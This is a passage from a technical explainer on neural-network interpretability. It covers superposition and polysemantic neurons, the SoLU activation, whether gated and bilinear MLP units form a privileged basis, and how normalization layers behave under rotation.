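The task in the other experiment requires the ReLU. The features now range from −1 to 1, and the network has to output the absolute value of each. Each feature needs two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the network learned to compute each absolute value this way.

A network with 100 features and 40 neurons can compute 20 absolute values exactly. When features were always present, or present 30% of the time, every neuron was monosemantic. At 10%, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and at 3%, a small group that handled unimportant features became highly polysemantic. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. These networks both store features in superposition and compute with them there.

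Elhage and colleagues worked out how one ReLU neuron can help compute the absolute values of two features. The neuron receives 2x₁ − ½x₂ and feeds the outputs for |x₁| and |x₂| with weights ½ and 2. If x₂ = −1 and x₁ = 0, it outputs 0.5, which adds the correct 1 to |x₂| and an error of only 0.25 to |x₁|. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, it outputs 2, which adds the correct 1 to |x₁| but an error of 4 to |x₂|. In that case, a separate neuron fires and pushes the total for |x₂| below zero, and the output ReLU sets it to zero. The uneven weights therefore produce one small error and one large error that is easy to cancel.

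Many neurons in this network had one feature with a large weight and several with small ones. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its main feature, and the weaker ones from a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues note that neurons in real language models often look like this. Someone who examines only the strongest activations of such a neuron will overestimate how monosemantic it is.

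### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

In these toy models, neurons become polysemantic because features outnumber them, but this can also happen in networks with at least as many neurons as features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on such networks. Random starting weights can put several features close to the same neuron, and training then keeps them there even though other neurons are free. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not proof of superposition, which requires showing that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has neurons.

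The starting point of training can also make neurons more monosemantic. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, made toy networks more monosemantic by changing which local minimum training reached, without raising the loss. The more monosemantic minima had moderately negative biases. In at least some cases, then, the loss does not determine whether neurons are polysemantic, which depends on the details of training.

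Interference may also do less harm than suggested by the toy models, whose main experiments use features that appear independently of each other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained autoencoders (networks that compress their input and reconstruct it) on correlated features, and found that much of the interference can reinforce the correct output. These autoencoders apply the ReLU when reconstructing the input. If the finding also holds for hidden ReLU layers, interference would do less to push correlated features onto separate neurons.

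*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs networks whose features are less aligned with single neurons than those in the toy networks. These networks spread each feature over more neurons and can still compute with it. The designs are idealized, so they show that such arrangements are possible, but not whether training finds them.

### Moving the axes

If the activation function causes alignment, moving its axes should move the activations. Bird (2025) tested this in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, using autoencoders that reconstruct handwritten digits or small photographs. Ordinary tanh acts on each native coordinate separately. Bird's version takes the component of the activation vector along each chosen direction bᵢ, applies tanh to it, and sums the results along the same directions. For n neurons and 2n directions arranged in opposite pairs, this is ordinary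 tanh in rotated axes.

Bird rotated a cone through the plane containing two of the chosen directions and recorded the fraction of the compressed middle layer's activation vectors inside it at each angle. If activations gather around the directions, this fraction peaks each time the cone passes one. In the main experiment, with 24 neurons and 48 directions, the cone extended about 26 degrees from its axis.

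Before training, almost no activations fell inside the cone. After training, the fraction rose and fell in step with the chosen directions. The peaks reached about 90% of the data in some planes, while many other planes had almost none. In a network with 10 neurons and 20 directions, Bird also ran the cone through planes built from random directions and from the native axes, and neither gave a regular signal. The networks in the main experiment had no activation function before the middle layer, so the function did not shape the activations there directly. Training must have moved them by changing the earlier weights.

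For rotated tanh, the symmetry argument predicts part of this result. Bird used Gaussian starting weights, gradient descent with momentum, and no normalization. None of these favours particular axes, so rotating the activation function rotates the whole training run. If activations gather on the native axes with ordinary tanh, they must gather on the rotated axes with rotated tanh. The experiment is informative because it shows that tanh produces alignment and that nothing else in this setup singles out the native axes.

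The results vary more when the function's special directions don't form an ordinary set of axes. With n + 1 evenly spaced directions, activations in the smaller networks gathered as far from the directions as possible, while in the larger networks they gathered on the directions. With many more than 2n directions, both patterns occurred. Some networks also gave a signal only with a much wider cone. The activation function clearly affects where activations gather, but whether they gather on its special directions or between them depends on both the function and the network.

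Bird also examined a few of the chosen directions in a network trained on photographs. Activations along one direction were strongly negative for ships and airplanes and positive for frogs and horses, which he interprets as a contrast between sky or water and woodland. He picked these examples by hand, and other directions did not vary clearly with the type of image.

### Removing the axes

In the follow-up paper *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird (2025) compared ordinary tanh with an isotropic version, which has no special directions. Isotropic tanh keeps the direction of a vector z and changes its length from ‖z‖ to tanh(‖z‖). The two functions give the same output for vectors along the neuron axes and differ elsewhere. Bird trained five autoencoders with each function on the same photographs. The two groups were otherwise set up identically,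 with 18 neurons in the middle layer.

This time, for every pair of native axes, he took the activation vectors within about 41 degrees of the plane they span and projected them onto it. He then overlaid all 153 planes in one density plot. With ordinary tanh, the activations formed narrow beams along the axes or the diagonals between them as training went on, while with isotropic tanh they spread smoothly around the circle.

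The number of projected points rose from about 2,000 early in training to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh, but stayed near 2,000 with isotropic tanh. These totals add up the points from all the planes, and a vector that lies along one axis counts in 17 of them. The totals therefore measure how concentrated the activations are, not how many images are involved.

Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero, gave a similar contrast with an isotropic counterpart. Leaky ReLU doesn't level off for large inputs as tanh does, so levelling off can't be the cause of the beams. The beams first appeared at right angles with tanh and in opposite pairs with leaky ReLU.

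In a deeper autoencoder, some isotropic networks also formed clusters, but these did not line up with the native axes. Bird attributes these clusters to the data. The method can also produce faint patterns along the axes. Many of the projected planes meet there, so the method counts a chance excess of points near an axis repeatedly. Bird reproduced these patterns with random points. They were much weaker than the beams in the tanh networks, although he compared the plots by eye, without a statistical test.

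The networks with beams also tended to reconstruct images less accurately. Bird treats this result as preliminary. If it holds, alignment is partly a side effect of the activation function and not always the best arrangement for the task. Both studies use small autoencoders, whose middle layer only has to hold the features needed to reconstruct a few thousand pixels. They show that an elementwise function can cause alignment, but a language model's MLP has to fit far more features into its neurons.

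### An activation function designed for alignment

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues tried to strengthen the incentive in full-size language models. They replaced GELU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), with a function that they call SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

SoLU multiplies each neuron's input xᵢ by exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(xⱼ) over all neurons j in the layer. A neuron with a large input therefore suppresses the others. For example, SoLU maps (4, 1, 4, 1) to about (2, 0, 2, 0). It also shrinks a feature spread over several neurons more than one aligned with a single neuron. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU maps the first to about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), keeping 95% of its length, and the second to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), keeping 25%.

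Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm straight after SoLU removed almost all of this gap. With the LayerNorm, models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes on about 20 text passages that activated it strongly. They marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models from 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and 60% in the SoLU models. One rater found about 20% in the ordinary models and 60% in the SoLU models.

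In the 64-layer model, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which chance could easily produce. The researchers suggest that larger models may have more sophisticated neurons, which take more than two minutes to understand. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the two, so SoLU did not cause all of the improvement.

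Some neurons responded to quite specific kinds of text. In a one-layer model, one neuron fired on text in base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. Its output weights raised the probability of similar strings and lowered that of common English words, which confirmed that it was a base64 neuron. Larger models had separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

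### Features that SoLU hid

The extra LayerNorm made SoLU competitive, but it also undid part of its purpose. Multiplying the whole input of a LayerNorm by a positive constant doesn't change the result. The sum in the softmax is such a constant, which gives

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x · exp(x)).

When SoLU shrinks a vector because it spreads over many neurons, LayerNorm can scale it up again. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this creates two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate the activations whenever they are present. Other features are represented by small activations that a researcher would hardly notice, and LayerNorm amplifies them when no aligned feature is present.

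One of the researchers tested this suspicion on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand text examples by whether they fit this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was not blind, but the result fits the suspicion. SoLU may have made some features easier to find and others harder, and a researcher who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly conclude that they contained every feature. Performance recovered once small activations could carry features again. This was some of the first evidence for superposition in language models, though the researchers call it circumstantial.

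A note added to *Softmax Linear Units* after publication gives a more pessimistic view of the paper's ratings. It says that a neuron's strongest activations are weak evidence of whether it is monosemantic overall, especially when the model's design encourages those activations to be clean. The 60% figure therefore applies only to the strongest activations, which SoLU was designed to clean up.

### After SoLU

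In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, since no feature can use a combination of neurons, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

A model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't shows how a polysemantic neuron can reduce loss. Suppose there are four equally common features, A, B, C and D, only one of which is ever present, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty when A is present but has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss is lower because the polysemantic neuron splits the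 cases evenly and so gives more information about the next token.

This argument applies to cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, but doesn't always hold for squared error. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes can't make a language model fully monosemantic, and turned to sparse autoencoders, which leave the model unchanged. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In their main experiment, the list had 4,096 directions for an MLP of 512 neurons. The autoencoder was trained on squared error, so the argument about the single neuron doesn't apply to it in the same way.

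*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) applies SoLU outside language models, using it in the narrow layers of small image networks to reduce interference between features. The goal is only to limit interference because, according to the paper, removing it completely would probably reduce the network's performance to that of a linear one.

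Ordinary neurons have also proved more useful than the SoLU work might suggest. De Varda and colleagues point out that the circuits Arora and colleagues traced through MLP neurons in 2026 are as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, although nobody had changed that model's activation function to make its neurons easier to interpret.

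## Whether the hidden units of gated and bilinear layers form a privileged basis

A plain MLP applies one function to each hidden unit, but most current language models use gated MLPs, in which each hidden unit is the product of two numbers. Multiplying coordinate by coordinate also treats the axes differently from other directions. But for some weights, a different set of units can compute exactly the same function.

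### Three vectors per unit

A hidden unit in a gated layer has a gate vector v and a value vector w, which read from the input x, and an output vector p, which writes to the residual stream. The unit's activation is

a = σ(v·x) (w·x),

where σ is a fixed function, and the unit adds a·p to the stream. The whole layer computes P(σ(Vx) ⊙ Wx). The rows of V and W are the gate and value vectors, the columns of P are the output vectors, and ⊙ stands for elementwise multiplication. The common versions differ only in σ.

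| Layer | σ(z) |
|---|---|
| GLU | sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) |
| ReGLU | ReLU(z) |
| GeGLU | GELU(z) |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z) |
| Bilinear | z |

SwiGLU is the usual choice for gated layers. Muse Glimmer uses it, and so do the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi models studied in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025). The Gemma 2 models in that study use GeGLU. Llama-style models typically leave out biases (*Same Function, Different Gradients*, 2026), so the formulas here have none.

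Bilinear layers are mostly a research tool, but they perform almost as well as ReGLU and SwiGLU layers. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained 6-layer language models of about 30 million parameters with each of the three kinds of layer. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 for bilinear layers, 1.332 for ReGLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU. After the same training time, the three losses were within 0.001 of each other.

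### Rescaling a unit

If we replace w with cw and p with p/c, the activation becomes ca and the product a·p stays the same. This works in every gated layer for any nonzero c, including negative ones. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the whole-layer version, which multiplies the value matrix by any invertible diagonal matrix and P by its inverse. A plain GELU or ReLU unit does not allow a sign flip, and Sweeney explains that a gated unit does because the flipped sign acts on the value w·x and never passes through σ.

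Rescaling the gate vector of a SwiGLU unit changes the unit's function in a way that rescaling the value or output vector cannot undo. If we replace v with bv for a positive b, the ratio SiLU(bz)/SiLU(z) approaches b as z approaches 0, but behaves like b·e^((b−1)z) for very negative z, so it is constant only if b = 1. A negative b also fails, because it opens the gate on inputs that used to close it. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that a SwiGLU layer therefore has one free scale per hidden unit, like a ReLU layer, but that this scale involves only the value and output vectors.

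ReGLU also allows positive rescalings of v, because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In a bilinear layer, we can multiply both v and w by any nonzero numbers and divide p by their product. We can also swap v and w, because (v·x)(w·x) does not depend on the order. Swapping them in a SwiGLU unit changes the function it computes. For example, if v·x = 2 and w·x = −3, the activation is SiLU(2) · (−3), or about −5.3. After the swap, it is SiLU(−3) · 2, or about −0.3.

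### The sign of an activation is a convention

Unlike a ReLU neuron, a SwiGLU neuron can have a strongly negative activation, which subtracts a multiple of its output vector p from the residual stream. Flipping the signs of both p and the linear input vector w doesn't change the model's function, so an activation of −5.3 in one model could be 5.3 in an equivalent model. Weight decay doesn't affect this choice of sign, because flipping a vector doesn't change its length.

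The sign matters when people interpret a neuron from the texts with its highest activations. A SwiGLU neuron can have both strong positive and strong negative activations, and which of them are positive is arbitrary. The texts with the highest activations show only the positive ones, so looking at the texts with the most negative activations as well gives a fuller picture of the neuron.

The same problem affects comparisons between weights. Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models by the angles between their three vectors. Flipping both w and p changes the sign of the cosine between v and p, so they used only its absolute value. The cosine between w and p stays the same, so its sign doesn't depend on the convention. In all 12 models, the median of this cosine was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Early neurons therefore tend to write the direction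 that w reads, and late neurons tend to write its opposite.

The gate can also reverse the sign of a unit's output when v·x is weakly negative, because SiLU is negative there, with a minimum of about −0.28 near −1.28. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons where this reversal clearly matters, although people often treat SiLU as a smooth ReLU.

Gradients also depend on the choice of scale. If we multiply w by c and divide p by c, the gradient of the loss with respect to w shrinks by a factor of c and the gradient with respect to p grows by the same factor. The product of a unit's activation and the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation does not depend on the scale, because the factors of c cancel.

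### Rotating the hidden layer

A bilinear layer with two units multiplies the gate numbers s = Vx elementwise by the values t = Wx. If s and t are both (1, 0), their product is (1, 0). If both are (0, 1), it is (0, 1). If we apply the rotation test by rotating s and t by 45 degrees before multiplying, the product is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so no later matrix can recover the two different outputs.

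The argument extends to any number of units and any σ in the table. Suppose there are invertible matrices A, C and B such that

σ(As) ⊙ Ct = B(σ(s) ⊙ t) for every s and t.

Comparing the terms with t_k in coordinate i gives

c_ik · σ((As)_i) = b_ik · σ(s_k).

If c_ik is not zero, σ((As)_i) depends only on s_k. Row i of C can therefore have only one nonzero entry, and the only nonzero entry of row i of A must be in the same column. This leaves only reorderings and rescalings, so no rotation that mixes units is allowed. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) likewise concludes that the hidden layers of SwiGLU, GLU, GeGLU and ReGLU allow permutations but not general rotations, as long as the gate and value vectors are permuted in the same way.

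This derivation treats s and t as independent and able to take any value, but in a real layer both come from the same x. In Muse Glimmer, for example, 6,656 input coordinates determine 19,968 gate numbers and 19,968 values. Particular weights could therefore allow changes that the general rule excludes. A harder question is whether another set of units, with different input vectors, could compute the same function.

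### A bilinear layer as a tensor

Bilinear layers are the easiest place to study this question, because we can write their function without mentioning hidden units. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, expresses such a layer as a third-order tensor, which is an array of numbers with three indices. Output coordinate k of the layer is

y_k = Σ_ab T_kab x_a x_b, where T_kab = Σ_i p_ki v_ia w_ib.

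The sum is over the hidden units i, so the tensor has no index for them. Its three indices refer to one output coordinate and two input coordinates. For a bilinear layer of Muse Glimmer's size, the tensor would have about 295 billion entries, all determined by 399 million weights.

Since x_a x_b equals x_b x_a, only the average of T_kab and T_kba affects the output. Each unit therefore enters the function through its output vector p and the symmetric matrix

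M = ½(vwᵀ + wvᵀ).

The layer's function determines only the symmetric version of the tensor, so whether it determines the units depends on how many ways this tensor can be split into a sum of terms of this form.

### Two units that can mix

Suppose a layer with inputs x₁ and x₂ has hidden units x₁² and x₂², and its two outputs copy them. We can replace the second unit with (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), which equals x₁² − x₂². Subtracting the new second unit from the first gives x₂², so a new output matrix restores the original function. For the input (3, 1), the hidden activations change from (9, 1) to (9, 8), but the outputs are still 9 and 1, so the function doesn't determine these hidden units.

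In another layer with two inputs, the hidden axes are completely arbitrary. Let the units be (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and 2x₁x₂. An input at angle φ and distance r from the origin gives a hidden vector at angle 2φ and distance r². Changing v and w can rotate the input by any angle, which rotates the hidden vector by twice that angle. After a 45-degree rotation of the hidden vector, for example, one of the units is (x₁ + 2.41x₂)(x₁ − 0.41x₂)/1.41, which is still a product of two linear functions. The next matrix can then undo the rotation, so this layer passes the rotation test even though it multiplies elementwise.

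Such mixing usually fails when there are many inputs. The matrix M of a single unit has rank at most 2, meaning that the matrix's output has at most two independent directions. If two units read from four independent directions, any mixture that contains both has rank 4, so no single unit can compute it. One example is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. A single unit's product (v·x)(w·x) is zero for every input at right angles to v, but whatever v is, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ is nonzero for some of those inputs. With two inputs, the rank cannot exceed 2, so this obstacle disappears.

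We can still freely rotate a group of any number of units that share an input vector v, because the group computes a linear function of x multiplied by the common factor v·x. For example, the sum of (v·x)(w₁·x) and (v·x)(w₂·x) is (v·x)((w₁ + w₂)·x), which a single unit can compute. The same is true of units that share a gate vector in a SwiGLU layer.

Counting parameters gives a rough idea of which case is typical. A symmetric tensor with d inputs and d outputs has d²(d + 1)/2 independent numbers. Each unit has 3d − 2 free parameters, because its three weight vectors can be rescaled against each other without changing the tensor. For d = 2, the tensor has 6 numbers and two units have 8 free parameters, so different pairs of units must be able to produce the same tensor. For a bilinear layer of Muse Glimmer's size, the tensor has about 147 billion numbers and the units have about 399 million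 free parameters. A continuous family of equivalent units is therefore unlikely, although the count doesn't rule one out.

### When a function determines its units

Mathematicians have proved uniqueness results for closely related problems, the simplest of which concerns squared units (bilinear units with v = w). *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with three inputs, two squared units and two outputs. The function this network computes determines its hidden units, up to their order and scale, if the output matrix is invertible and the two input vectors are not parallel.

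The example with x₁² and x₂² does not contradict this, because the replacement unit x₁² − x₂² is a product of two different linear functions, not a square. The layer's function determines the original units if every unit must be a square, but not necessarily if units can multiply two different linear functions of the input.

Two outputs can be enough to determine many squared units. Beorchia and Galuppi (2021), in *Generic identifiability of pairs of ternary forms*, recall a classical theorem that there is generally only one way to write two quadratic functions of n variables as weighted sums of the same n squares. This uniqueness fails with only one output. For example, x₁² + x₂² is the sum of the squared coordinates along any two perpendicular axes in the (x₁, x₂) plane.

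Usevich and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for the hidden units of larger layers to be unique. For squared units with 6,656 inputs and 6,656 outputs, it covers up to 9,983 hidden units, or about 1.5 per output. Muse Glimmer has three per output, which is above this limit. Usevich and colleagues note that stronger theorems could extend the condition, so a layer outside it may still have unique units.

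The remaining freedom is then the kind already described. For networks whose activation function is a single power, *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) states that generic weights allow only permutations and rescalings of the neurons. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) shows that residual connections can remove even the continuous rescalings. In a gated MLP, w and p can still be rescaled, because the rescaling cancels inside the layer, before the residual connection adds the layer's output to the stream.

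For bilinear units with two different input vectors, the relevant theorems concern sums of terms that each combine an output vector with a low-rank matrix. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) proves that such a sum is generically unique if the number of terms does not exceed either of two limits. For rank-2 matrices and d inputs, the limits are the number of outputs and (d − 2)². A layer of Muse Glimmer's width would therefore satisfy the condition with up to 6,656 hidden units, but not with 19,968.

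*On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (Yang, 2013) gives a weaker result for wider layers. If the terms have fewer free parameters than the tensor has entries, and there are at least as many pairs of input coordinates as terms, then a general tensor of this kind has only finitely many decompositions. Both conditions hold for 19,968 terms with rank-2 matrices and Muse Glimmer's dimensions, which give about 664 million parameters, 295 billion entries and 22 million pairs. Having finitely many decompositions rules out a continuous change of units, such as a gradual rotation.

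The two theorems support the rank argument and the parameter count, but they don't prove that the units of any trained layer are unique. Both are about arbitrary rank-2 matrices, while bilinear units give symmetric ones, and a theorem about almost all arbitrary matrices can fail for this special case. Trained weights can also have structure that random weights lack, for example if several units share an input vector.

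Deep networks are harder to analyse. According to *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025), derivative-based methods lose their link to standard tensor decompositions when a network has more than two layers. Usevich and colleagues prove that a deep polynomial network without biases has finitely many representations, apart from reordering and rescaling its hidden units, if the same is true of each pair of consecutive layers, possibly with fewer inputs.

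### Analysing the tensor without neurons

Sharkey's reason for preferring bilinear layers doesn't depend on whether their units are unique. A ReLU layer multiplies each hidden value by 1 or 0, depending on all the input features together. A bilinear layer multiplies each hidden value by v·x, which is linear in the input. If the input is a sum of features, the output is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, and researchers can study each pair separately.

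Sharkey also writes that the choice of directions for this analysis is somewhat arbitrary, because linear maps imply no privileged basis. This is true of V and W separately, but the elementwise product pairs each row of V with a row of W, so rotating the outputs of both maps generally does more than rotate their product.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) argue in *Weight-based Decomposition* that the neurons of an ordinary MLP are a privileged basis, which prevents researchers from rewriting the layer in terms of features. Researchers can rewrite a bilinear layer this way because they can express the inputs and outputs of its tensor in any basis. The hidden units may still be unique, but the analysis doesn't need them.

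The method of Pearce and colleagues starts from a chosen direction u in the output space, such as the one that raises the score of the digit 3. The output along u is xᵀQx, where Q is the sum of the units' matrices M, each weighted by u·p. Since Q is symmetric, it has eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … at right angles to each other, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and

u·y = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

This formula is exact. If we rotate the input space, the eigenvectors rotate with it, so the method doesn't depend on the choice of input axes. However, different output directions have different eigenvectors, so these don't form a single basis for the whole layer.

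Pearce and colleagues first applied the method to classifiers of handwritten digits with one bilinear layer. The most important eigenvectors often looked like a stroke of the digit or a whole digit. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, and the similarities were higher in larger models. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. A method that ignores the neurons can therefore find consistent and recognizable directions.

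They also tested the method on a task with a known answer, training a network to detect images that resembled either a particular handwritten "1" or its negative, with light and dark reversed. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector alone was enough for the task. Squaring the match with the eigenvector suits this task because it gives the same result for the image and its negative.

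For language models, the output directions came from sparse autoencoders. One autoencoder feature, in a 6-layer model trained on simple stories, responds to negations such as "not" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good". Its largest interactions were between directions for negation and directions for negative words, which is consistent with the model reversing the sentiment after "not". The feature's interaction matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66.

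A single bilinear unit would produce a similar pattern. If v and w are at right angles and have length 1, then

(v·x)(w·x) = ½(e₁·x)² − ½(e₂·x)²,

where e₁ = (v + w)/√2 and e₂ = (v − w)/√2. The eigenvectors are a sum and a difference, while the two things being multiplied are v and w. If v stands for negation and w for a negative word, each eigenvector mixes the two concepts. For such a computation, the pair v and w is easier to interpret than the eigenvectors.

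The approximation from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 counting only inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this circuit by hand. Across many features in three language models, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 on inputs where the feature was active, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features.

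These numbers depend heavily on how the sparse autoencoder is trained. When Pearce and colleagues trained one for 16 times as many steps, the mean correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. They acknowledge that in deep models the method relies on output directions learned from data. They also expect that when many eigenvalues are large, the eigenvectors will be less interpretable because they have to be orthogonal.

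The approach can also be applied to layers that are not bilinear. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the quadratic function that best approximates an MLP or gated layer for normally distributed inputs. In a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance of the output on artificial inputs that imitate the digits, so most of what that network computed could be described without its neuron axes. The figure may be much lower for a language model's MLP, because digit recognition is an easy task.

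### What the gate adds

In *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, the blogger guydar argues that SwiGLU has an advantage over bilinear layers because it has an additional privileged basis "induced by the gates", which guydar considers generally good for interpretability. Since SiLU(z) is z · sigmoid(z), a SwiGLU unit is a bilinear unit multiplied by sigmoid(v·x), a number between 0 and 1, where v·x is the gate's input. guydar presents these ideas as untested, but the algebra supports the claim that the gate adds privilege.

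The effect is easiest to see in ReGLU, where a unit's output bends along the surface v·x = 0. Units with other gate directions bend elsewhere, so the positions of the bends determine the gate directions. SiLU has no bends, but a similar argument works with complex inputs. SiLU(z) equals z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which grows without limit as z approaches πi. Each unit's output therefore grows without limit near its own set of complex inputs, determined by v, and the output near those inputs determines w and p up to their shared scale. According to Usevich and colleagues, Charles Fefferman used the same kind of evidence to identify the weights of deep tanh networks.

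The gate thus determines the units in cases where the tensor does not. The bilinear units x₁² and x₂² can be replaced by x₁² and x₁² − x₂², because the difference is also a single bilinear unit. The corresponding SwiGLU units, x₁SiLU(x₁) and x₂SiLU(x₂), cannot be replaced in this way, because their difference is not a single SwiGLU unit.

Units with the same gate vector are an exception because they can mix freely. Flipping the signs of several gate vectors can also leave the layer unchanged, but this requires a coincidence in the weights. Since SiLU(−z) = SiLU(z) − z, flipping the sign of a unit's gate vector v changes its output by −(v·x)(w·x)p, and these changes must sum to exactly zero across the flipped units.

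The effect of the gate's activation function also depends on the data. Like GELU, SiLU is close to a straight line when its input is large and positive or close to zero. If the input to each gate stayed within one of these ranges for all the text a model receives, the layer would behave almost like a bilinear one, and the activation function would do little to fix the units beyond what the tensor already does.

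Pearce and colleagues tested how much a trained model depends on the gate's nonlinearity. They fine-tuned TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, gradually making its gates linear over 120 million tokens, and then trained it on another 280 million. Its loss ended only about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept its nonlinear gates. But fine-tuning changed the weights, so the result doesn't show that the original layers were nearly bilinear.

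Networks also adapt to the gate they are trained with. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) compares SwiGLU with a gate that closes again for large positive inputs. In models with 9 million and 30 million parameters, the two gates differed by about 0.1%, in opposite directions at the two sizes. But suppressing the large positive gate values in trained SwiGLU models made them worse. It seems to matter little which shape a network is trained with, and more if the shape changes afterwards. The argument for a privileged basis applies to both shapes because both gates act on each unit separately.

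The units of a gated layer can be uniquely determined without being interpretable. The ReLU argument for aligned features relied on activations that are never negative, so it doesn't carry over to gated units. Gated layers have a different incentive to align features with units. Each unit can multiply only one pair of linear functions, so a layer that needs the product of "not" and "good" uses the fewest units if a single unit computes it. But the same unit can also detect "New" followed by "York". If v reads the sum of the directions for "not" and "New", and w reads the sum of the directions for "good" and "York", the unit responds correctly to both phrases and makes a mistake only when the wrong halves occur together, such as "not" with "York". If such combinations are rare, sharing the unit causes little error, as in the toy models with ReLU. Trained models do use these axes, since Arora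 and colleagues found small neuron circuits in a SwiGLU model.

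## How LayerNorm and RMSNorm behave under rotation

A transformer normalizes the residual vector before its sublayers (attention and the MLP) read it. The residual stream can therefore be rotated freely only if normalizing a rotated vector gives the same result as rotating the normalized vector. Without learned gains, this holds for RMSNorm and almost holds for LayerNorm. The effect of the gains depends on where the model applies them.

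### The steps of each formula

For a residual vector x with d coordinates,

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / r(x), where r(x) = √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ**1**) / r(x − μ**1**) + β

Here μ is the average of the coordinates of x, **1** is the vector (1, 1, …, 1), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vectors γ and β are learned. LayerNorm has four steps, and RMSNorm uses only scaling and gain:

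1. Centring subtracts the average from every coordinate.
2. Scaling divides the vector by the root-mean-square of its coordinates.
3. The gain multiplies coordinate i by γᵢ.
4. The bias adds β.

For example, if x = (4, 1, 1), with gains of 1 and no bias, LayerNorm subtracts the average, 2, to get (2, −1, −1), then divides by 1.41 to get (1.41, −0.71, −0.71). RMSNorm divides x by 2.45 to get (1.63, 0.41, 0.41).

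Scaling is the only nonlinear step. Centring multiplies x by the fixed matrix M = I − **11**ᵀ/d, and the gain multiplies by a diagonal matrix D with γ on its diagonal.

### RMSNorm's scaling allows every rotation

A rotation R preserves length, so r(Rx) = r(x), and therefore Rx/r(Rx) = R(x/r(x)). This means the scaling is rotation-equivariant, and it is one of the radial functions in the table of symmetries. The constant ε doesn't affect this, because it is added to a squared length, which R preserves.

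Other invertible matrices don't have this property. Suppose we double the first of two coordinates. Dividing by the RMS maps both (1, 0) and its doubled version, (2, 0), to (1.41, 0). It maps (0, 1), which the doubling doesn't change, to (0, 1.41). A matrix B that accounted for the doubling after this division would therefore have to be the identity. But the division leaves (1, 1) unchanged and maps its doubled version, (2, 1), to (1.26, 0.63), so no B works.

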